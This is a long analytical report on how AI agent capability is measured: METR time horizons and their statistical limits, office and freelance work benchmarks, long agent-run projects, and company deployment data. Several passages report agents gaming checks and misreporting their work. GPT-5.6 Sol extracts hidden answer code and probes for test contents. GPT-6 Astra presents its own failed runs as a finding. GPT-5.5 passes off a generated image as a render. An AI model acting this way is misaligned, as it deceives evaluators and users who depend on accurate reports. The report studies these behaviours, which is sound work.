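| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 5 to 66 hours |

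The figure for Opus 4.6 includes a correction METR made in March 2026 after finding a mistake in its curve fitting. The other figures are from January. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 may be somewhat larger than it looks.

By then, the tasks were becoming too easy. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 was more than twice the length of METR's longest task, which would take a person under 30 hours. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that the chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete. METR added its warning about estimates above 16 hours in May, when it published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

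METR then relied more on other evidence. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. It also ran a few tests of its own, such as a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest has no top score, so a stronger model can always do better. Strong performance on it was one of the main reasons METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks.

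A judgement like that is harder to compare across models than a number of hours. The evidence also comes partly from Anthropic, the company under assessment, which could review and edit METR's summaries before METR approved the final text.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which measured public models' ability to do work that could speed up AI research. The new collection includes much longer tasks. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

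This does not mean that growth sped up during 2026. The doubling time depends heavily on which models METR includes, as its January estimates show:

| Models released | Original tasks | Version 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days METR had already estimated for models since 2024. The table also shows how much the choice of tasks affects the estimates. The two collections shared most of their tasks, but the new one shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth because it lowered the horizon estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed.

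### Why 80% horizons are so short

If an agent's risk of failure stayed constant throughout every task, its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Measured 80% horizons are much shorter than that. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 below are METR's from August 2025, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
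| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | just over 1 hour | about 0.1 | 3.9 hours |

A low ratio means success falls slowly as tasks get longer. The slope for Opus 4.6 is about 0.6, so each doubling of task length reduces its odds of success by only about a third. The model completes some tasks that take a person days but fails others that take half an hour.

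This pattern would arise if tasks of the same length differed greatly in difficulty for agents. Zhao proved that tasks with constant but different risks can produce METR's curve whenever the ratio is one quarter or less, as it is for all three models in the table.

The flat curves also have other causes. The mistake that METR corrected in March had lowered every model's 80% horizon, so the ratios for o3 and GPT-5 are probably too low. Random errors in the human times also flatten the curve. The ratio may not have fallen from one model to the next. In its March note, METR compared ways of predicting results on tasks left out of the calculation, and the best was a curve with the same slope for every model, which gives all models the same ratio.

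Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. In 83% of cases, the model either passed all its attempts at a task or failed them all. If the attempts were independent, this would happen in about 60% of cases. So a model that has passed a task once will probably pass it again.

Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. This length was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for the agent, it would be about 5.3 times shorter, even if the curve relating success to task length had a slope of 1. The failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks. This is helpful for a company that wants an agent to do the same job every week, because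 the company can learn most of what it needs to know from a few trials, but is much less helpful for one-off tasks.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

METR timed people on five of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that would take a person eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of tasks in the whole collection had no valid human times. Faisal says most of the human times in the November collection are also estimates.

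Timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, timing one 40-hour task would cost $16,000, and timing 100 would cost $1.6 million. METR must also pay people who give up or get the wrong answer, although it cannot use their times.

Measurements and estimates of how long a task takes people can both have large errors. In a March note, METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of experts' estimates fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at 40 hours could therefore easily take 10 hours or 160. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, because a task can appear among the longest either by being long or by being overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could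 not rule out anything from no change to a 60% drop.

Leaving out failed human attempts, as METR does, causes an error in the opposite direction, because a task's length then reflects only the people good enough to finish it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

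The doubling time is much more reliable. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because if every task is twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that affects long tasks differently from short ones would change the growth rate. This could have happened if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most capable people, making those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether it did.

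There are so few long tasks that a handful can also determine a model's score. *How to game the METR plot* warned that a developer could raise its model's horizon considerably by getting a few of the longest tasks right, through luck or by training too closely on similar problems. For example, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the minority of its tasks that are public. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%.

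Almost all of the difference came from the five tasks in METR's collection that belong to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of these, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 was generally good at this kind of work, which involves making a program run faster or score higher. METR thought the scores were probably genuine. But another equally reasonable choice of tasks would have reduced the headline figure by 40%.

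### Curves, software and cheating

A model's results on trivial tasks can change the estimate of how long a task it can complete. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on the shortest tasks, so even a few failures there make it fit the data much worse. The best fit is then a flatter curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR's March note tested this by counting every Opus 4.6 attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

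The note also reports results for about ten other curves. Among the reasonable ones, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most gave a 50% horizon below METR's official figure. Estimates for older models varied less, because METR had plenty of tasks both longer and shorter than their horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. When they estimated the relationship without this assumption, they found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for agents. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their approach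 predicted held-out results better than METR's.

This mainly affects how to interpret the early part of the trend, when models went from completing tasks of a few minutes to tasks of about an hour. Some of that growth may reflect only a modest improvement. It does not cast doubt on the later growth, since the leading models are now far beyond 30 minutes. But nobody yet knows whether the relationship stays steady for tasks of a week or more.

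METR can learn only a limited amount about a single task from six attempts. An agent with an 80% chance of success would pass all six about 26% of the time, so METR cannot use six passes to distinguish it from an agent that almost never fails. These errors largely average out across 228 tasks.

An agent's performance also depends on the software that gives it tools and runs its loop. In January, METR compared its old software with a new system on the same tasks. With the new system, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes. Most of these differences were probably due to chance. METR found a clear difference for only two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3. On the enlarged collection of tasks, the horizons of the three models it tested barely changed. But the two systems were fairly similar, so the comparison does not show how much specially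 designed software could help.

Cheating can distort a time horizon much more. METR (2026) found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with its standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests it would face. METR has to detect such attempts and decide whether to count them as failures. It concluded that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it handled them.

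### Tasks that require judgement

All of these calculations assume that a grader can tell success from failure. For the November update, METR also included tasks where the quality of the work is a matter of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America and Faisal both report that models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. METR (2026) had already used a similar test in September, when one of its five tasks for assessing Claude Opus 5.5 used a collection of rated conceptual arguments.

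The evidence on how well models design evaluations is less clear. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal agrees that none was good enough for METR to use, but also quotes a METR grade of "borderline above the bar" for Opus 5.5, compared with "clearly below the bar" for every model a year earlier. Yet according to the article's summary, no model cleared the bar.

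Both accounts could be right if METR set the bar lower than it would for an evaluation it planned to use, or if the grade describes a typical design rather than the best one. Neither article defines the bar, so the dispute is unresolved. Judging by the grades, models improved considerably within a year, but the staff's verdict suggests that METR could not yet hand this work over to the models.

Earlier tests showed similar weaknesses. On an open-ended research task in June, Mythos 5 showed poor judgment about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult software tasks, though it solved some that no public model had solved before.

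METR has too few judgement tasks to estimate a doubling time. An expert has to read each new design, and the TASTE study found that researchers often disagree about the quality of research ideas. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". A horizon of a working week therefore applies to work that a grader can check, and there is no comparable figure for other work.

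### What a time horizon leaves out

The time horizon on METR's chart is not enough on its own to conclude that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people often share the chart as evidence for that conclusion.

METR does not publish horizons for very high reliability, such as 99%, because estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short and almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 98% of the time and would have no 99% horizon. Extending the fitted curve gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of around 20 seconds, but that figure mostly reflects the shape of the curve. To show directly that an agent succeeds 99% of the time at a particular job, a company would need about 300 consecutive successes.

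The horizon also leaves out most of the context of real work. An experienced employee who knows the code might finish a task much sooner than the newcomers whom METR times, so an agent that completes an eight-hour METR task may save that employee only a few hours. METR's tasks also rarely require the agent to deal with other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when reviewers judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The gap between measured horizons and those on real work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that 80% horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google are more than 30 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's data.

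Finally, METR's grader treats every failure the same. It would give a zero to an agent that stops halfway through a data transfer and reports that it is stuck, and also to one that overwrites the only copy of the data and reports success. Someone can finish the first agent's job, but the company may not find out about the lost data for weeks. Two agents with the same horizon could therefore do very different amounts of damage.

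## Tests of agents on real work

Several recent tests assess whether agents' work is good enough for an employer to use. People usually judge the finished report, chart or design. Even the strongest agents of November 2026 fail these tests more often than they pass, but during 2026 agents also finished some far larger projects with little human help.

### Epoch's own work

The research group Epoch AI tests agents on tasks that its staff do regularly. The idea came from the group's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which a researcher, Anson Ho, tried to hand over parts of his own job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the agents failed every task. The group has since expanded the trial into a larger test, the Epoch Automation Reports.

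Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the version from October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch graded the results with the rubric it would use for an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over.

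Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. The best models were stronger at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at designing informative experiments or interpreting results.

In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, the limit on how much text a model can produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This kind of mistake takes a lot of work to catch, because the finding sounds plausible and a manager would have to look at the individual runs to see what had happened.

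Design tasks produced more visible faults. Even with many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 made a graph too crowded to communicate much, while a human designer made a simple one. But Epoch has dropped a more basic chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work.

Dropping solved tasks makes progress look slower. If the 11 tasks average 65%, adding a twelfth with a score of 100% would raise the average to about 68%.

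Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's index of general capability. A pass-or-fail result can hide a lot of progress, since a model that scored 90% would also fail. The test is also a small sample of office work, with eleven tasks from one research group.

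### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of professional work and $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

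When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for later models up to Claude Fable 5. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) gives the newest scores, which Anthropic published in November.

| Agent | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects |
|---|---|---|
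| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 of 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The best score has risen more than sixteenfold in about 13 months. Some of the gain up to Fable 5 probably came from a better setup. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work until it passed review or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

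Xinzhiyuan (2026), in *AI打工大排行*, reports that Fable 5's first published score, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. Failing all the remaining projects would have lowered its score only to 14.6%.

Agents' success on the index's freelance projects did not fall as the time a person would need rose, which also complicates the use of time horizons. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music. A time horizon estimated from software tasks is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can do other work, such as an architect's 12-hour job.

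Grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an agent that opened the files and judged them as a client would. The team adjusted the agent to match human verdicts on older models, then used it to grade newer ones.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but accepted two to three times as much work as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom. It delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture that was supposed to show that model but came from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes to notice this, and agents are still weak at operating 3D software.

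Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar benchmarks. They expected agents that scored higher to be more useful in practice, but found the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that agents could take over a whole profession. An architect, for example, also has to find out what the client wants, while a freelance brief already includes much of that information.

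### Harder professional tasks

GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 1 November 2026, focuses on fields where its creators expect the strongest models to be most valuable. Its 206 tasks come from 14 specialist suppliers and cover 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design, biology and software engineering. On the day of release, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, at 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%.

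SemiAnalysis wanted a test that would stay difficult, so these low scores do not mean that agents can do only a fifth of professional work. The grading lowers scores further, because legal and financial tasks normally get either full credit or none. An agent that prepares a sound contract but omits one required clause may score zero. Models also lose points when their safety filters block a task in biology, cybersecurity or AI alignment. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. The first, stricter ranking is closer to what an employer would experience, since a blocked task is left undone.

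### What 65% of a rubric is worth

A model can score higher on a rubric without producing more useful work. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives an example from AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Fable 5.2 met the rubric's written requirements more often than Opus 5.5, but this advantage disappeared when judges compared their work directly. Opus 5.5 ranked slightly higher, by 1,800 points to 1,785. If the points work like chess ratings, Opus 5.5 would be expected to win about 52% of comparisons, which is almost a tie.

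The larger problem is the time it takes to find and repair the faults. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours and the rubric has 20 items. An agent's draft meets 13 of them, or 65%. The employee doesn't know which 13, so she has to check all 20. At ten minutes each, that takes 3 hours 20 minutes. The time she saves then depends on the repairs:

| Repairs to the seven faulty items | Repair time | Total time | Time saved |
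|---|---|---|---|
| She redoes them, at 30 minutes each | 3 h 30 min | 6 h 50 min | 3 h 10 min |
| They are the hard ones, at 60 minutes each | 7 h | 10 h 20 min | None (20 minutes lost) |
| The agent redoes them, with 10 minutes of her time each | 1 h 10 min | 4 h 30 min | 5 h 30 min |

In the first case, an agent that scores 65% saves 32% of her time. The second case may be closer to Epoch's experience, because Hong and colleagues suspect that the models got most of their points on the easier items. Proposing a research direction, for instance, is easier than designing an experiment to test it.

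The third case is plausible for some work with the newest models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), Fable 5.2 turned the poet W. H. Auden's famously demanding 1941 literature course into a website. Mollick found no major factual errors, but the first version was dull and the second too childish. The model also gave confident interpretations of the poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but found none of them on its own. If that is typical, people will spend most of their effort checking the model's work.

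When an agent's work is either acceptable or useless, trying the agent first saves time if checking the result takes less than the agent's success rate multiplied by the time a person would need to do the work. For an 11.5-hour freelance project, that allows about 17 minutes of checking at the 2.5% success rate of 2025, and about 4 hours 45 minutes at Fable 5.2's 41.3%. This calculation assumes that the checker catches every bad result, and it leaves out the cost of running the agent.

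If Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would come to about $360 per accepted project, which is less than the average fee of around $600 but more than the median of $200. Agents may therefore save money on only a minority of the projects they can complete.

An agent can be worth using even if all its work needs correction, so companies may report wide use of agents that would fail Epoch's test.

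### Two long projects that agents finished

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, described how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of Bun's code from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervised the work, which took 11 days.

The second project was a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, but it is very long and relies on many other results, and a computer can check it only if every step is spelled out. According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026), dozens of agents produced the computer-checked version in 11 days under one researcher.

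Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the newer model later formalised the proof in 30 hours. Hinchcliffe puts the number of agents at roughly 1,000. If all of them worked throughout, the second run used about 30,000 agent-hours, compared with 13,200 for 50 agents working for 11 days. The higher speed could therefore come from using more agents rather than more efficient ones.

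Greater model ability cannot explain why these projects succeeded when agents failed at Epoch's tasks. Claude had finished the Bun port by July, but in November stronger models still failed to meet Epoch's standard on much smaller jobs.

### Whether automatic checking explains the difference

Both projects could find mistakes with little human effort. Tests written in JavaScript can run on both the old and new versions of Bun, and any difference in the results points to a fault. A proof checker is stricter because it accepts only steps that follow from the rules of logic. A person then has to confirm only that the theorem is stated correctly and that the proof adds no assumptions. With these checks, agents can correct their errors and try again thousands of times without human attention. Astra had no similar check to show that it had misread its own experiment, and no program could determine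 for METR whether an AI-designed evaluation was worth using.

The pace of the port also suggests that it relied heavily on checks. An engineer working ten hours a day would have to read about 80 lines a minute to get through 535,000 lines in 11 days, which is too fast for anyone to review code properly.

But the two projects also differed from the tests in having unusually clear specifications. The old program defined what the new one should do, and the published proof supplied the argument, so the agents were largely translating something that already existed. A clear specification is probably not enough, since freelance briefs are fairly clear too and agents fail most of those projects. However, a brief leaves much of the client's taste unstated, so it leaves far more open than the original code does.

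Expert supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. An engineer and a researcher oversaw the long projects, while Epoch's agents worked alone. A supervisor who pointed out in time that the token budget was too low might have saved Astra's experiment. Epoch's design cannot measure how much such help would add.

Anthropic could also spend far more on computing for Fermat's Last Theorem than the $150 per project that Fable 5 had for freelance work. More spending does not always help, though. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a code change is good enough for a real project to accept. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 scored lower on it at the highest effort setting, which cost an average of $44.70 per task, than at the next setting down. Extra computing is more likely to help when a reliable check can identify the good attempts.

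FrontierCode also shows the limits of automatic checks in programming, since a change may pass its tests and still be too badly organised to accept. Fable 5.2's best score was 49.1%, although programmers can test much of what their code does. On GDPx, GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly in software engineering. Agents can also succeed at tasks that no program can grade, such as Epoch's basic charts and the 99 freelance projects that Fable 5.2 completed.

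Automatic checking is therefore neither necessary for success nor enough to guarantee it. It probably still explains a good part of the contrast, because it lets one supervisor oversee far more work than they could read and makes heavy spending worthwhile. A fair test would give the same agents the same project, budget and supervisor, with and without automatic checking. None of these benchmarks or projects makes that comparison.

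Selection is another difficulty, because the port and the proof became known through their success, whereas Epoch and the Remote Labor Index chose their tasks in advance and counted the failures. Both successes also come from Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025 and has an interest in showing what Claude can do. A firm that wants to port its own software would need to know how many similar attempts people abandoned, which it can't learn from two successes.

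## Studies of agents in use at companies

A company that deploys an agent also decides how much it may do before a person checks its work. Records of deployed agents therefore reflect managers' caution as well as the agents' ability, and the two are hard to separate.

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) questioned engineers who build such agents. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the 20 teams and the 86 survey respondents whose agents were in live use or a pilot. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2026.

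### Ten steps at a time

In the survey, 68% of the agents took no more than about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. (The higher limit is "at most 10" in the abstract and fewer than ten in the body.) Only 60 people answered this question, so the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points even in a random sample.

Teams mostly chose these limits. Sixteen of the 20 teams had set the order of their agent's steps in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It can decide how to do each step but not which step comes next.

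Short runs limit how many errors an agent can accumulate. If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step and doesn't correct its mistakes, it has a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error and a 37% chance of completing 100. It can still finish a 100-step job if a person checks its work every ten steps and corrects every mistake, but that takes ten checks. A ten-step limit doesn't show that the agent would fail at the eleventh step.

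Of 67 agents, 92.5% mainly served people rather than other software (52% served employees and 40% served customers). A person may notice a strange answer that another program would pass on. Several teams released their agents to colleagues first, because mistakes did less harm there and experts were close by.

The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. METR put o3's 50% time horizon at about two hours, and the best agents of late 2026 have far longer horizons, so the step counts are probably out of date. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The reasons for the limits, such as the consequences of a mistake, depend less on the model.

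The sample also leans towards successful deployments. Many respondents came from events at Berkeley and the researchers' own networks. The main results exclude companies that tried an agent and gave up, so an obstacle that stops deployment altogether would hardly appear in them.

### Reliability and missing tests

In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% of respondents named core technical performance as their top challenge, 17% named compliance and 3% named governance. The researchers conclude that reliability is the main difficulty. However, core technical performance also includes robustness and the ability to handle more users, so the share for reliability alone would be lower.

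Seven of the teams interviewed lacked tests that covered the whole job and relied on experts while they built some from scratch. Five found that the agent made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, especially when it had to combine different kinds of data. Five had older systems whose security and compliance requirements restricted what the agent could do. Some teams had more than one of these problems.

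Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark for their agent. Collecting and labelling the data for one could take months. In the survey, 74% of respondents relied on people to check the agent's work, 52% used a language model and 42% used fixed rules, though only 31 people answered. Teams that used a language model to check the work also had people review some of its assessments.

Coding agents were a rare case in which a compiler and tests could quickly reveal mistakes. The team behind the insurance agent might learn of a mistake only when an approval came late or someone lost money.

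Only one interviewed team let its agent explore freely. That agent worked in a sealed environment, and its changes had to pass strict automatic checks before reaching the live system. Another team's agent, which helped engineers deal with faults in live software, could only read the system and write bug reports. The contrast fits the idea that good checks let a company give an agent more freedom. But the sealed environment also limited the damage from mistakes, and comparing two teams can't show whether it or the checks mattered more.

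Few of the teams did any training. Fourteen used models as the developer supplied them, and only one used a model trained with reinforcement learning. Teams said fine-tuning took a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Switching to a newer model could break an agent, because the team had written the agent's instructions and tests around the old model's behavior. One team kept old models running for this reason.

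### What OpenAI's records show

AI developers can learn more by studying their own staff, because they have records of what employees asked agents to do and what happened next. In its September 2026 report, OpenAI described using an agent to estimate how long the task in each employee session would take a person and to judge whether the coding agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome.

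OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The last two rows below apply METR's formula for success rates to those figures, using the middle length of each group of tasks.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
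| Tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, but the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% estimate of 16 minutes is uncertain because the curve was fitted to only two points and 16 minutes is well outside the range of task lengths in the table. However, Naam's comparison of OpenAI's data with forecasts implies a similar 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. An employee who can discard bad attempts would have noticed a large improvement since March, while one who wanted to hand over work without checking it might have noticed very little.

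OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. Such a change could raise the overall success rate even if the agents are no better. For example, if agents succeed at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, the overall rate is 52% when researchers delegate equal numbers of each. If researchers learn to delegate three of the easier kind for every one of the harder, the rate rises to about 66%. A change in tasks could also lower the rate. According to the September report, researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which may have kept the rates down.

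Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Employees sometimes ask for things nobody could do, or abandon a request halfway. If a fifth of requests at every task length were like this, even a perfect agent would barely reach an 80% success rate. METR removes faulty tasks from its collection when it finds them, but nobody removes such requests from ordinary office work.

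The completion rate also depends heavily on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. In the September report, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If half of the successes still needed help in October, agents would have completed about 70% of such tasks with or without help, twice the figure in the table.

### Differences between kinds of work

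The success rate also depended on the type of task. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of these coding tasks. That overstates the failures, since the 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in.

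Company-wide obstacles can't easily explain this gap, because both kinds of work took place at one company with access to its own models. A simple theory about automatic checking doesn't explain it either, because engineers can test whether code for running a model is fast and gives the right output, yet agents did worse on that work. The coding tasks may have been longer or harder. OpenAI's comparison by type would be more informative if it held task length constant.

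Researchers used agents heavily despite the failures. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, on average, in October. More than two-thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Running time measures activity, not useful work, because an agent can run for hours without making progress. Researchers interviewed for the report complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement.

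OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, alternatively, 30% of its compute, though nobody had to make the trade. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence of risk, partly because of the survey's size and framing and partly because people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. The same doubts apply to OpenAI's survey.

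### Google and Anthropic

Google also has data on how well agents do its employees' work. Naam's comparison puts Google's 80% horizon at about nine minutes, close to the 12 minutes for OpenAI. The difference is not a basis for ranking the two companies, because their employees do different work and may differ in which tasks they delegate.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says that agents are automating some parts of AI research while people remain involved, but that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration". Both can be true. If coding takes up a fifth of a project and agents halve the coding time, the whole project gets only 10% shorter.

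Anthropic's published figures are much higher. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. By Anthropic's own estimate, the share of the company's AI research that Claude led grew from less than 1% in February to 26% six months later. Claude led a task if it completed most of it from a broad request, under a person's supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and TASTE showed how poorly models can judge research.

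The published rates do not establish that Anthropic's agents are better than OpenAI's, though they may well be. OpenAI counts only tasks that agents completed without intervention, while an agent at Anthropic can "lead" a task under supervision. Each company also defines its own task groups.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the outside evaluator METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees inside Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

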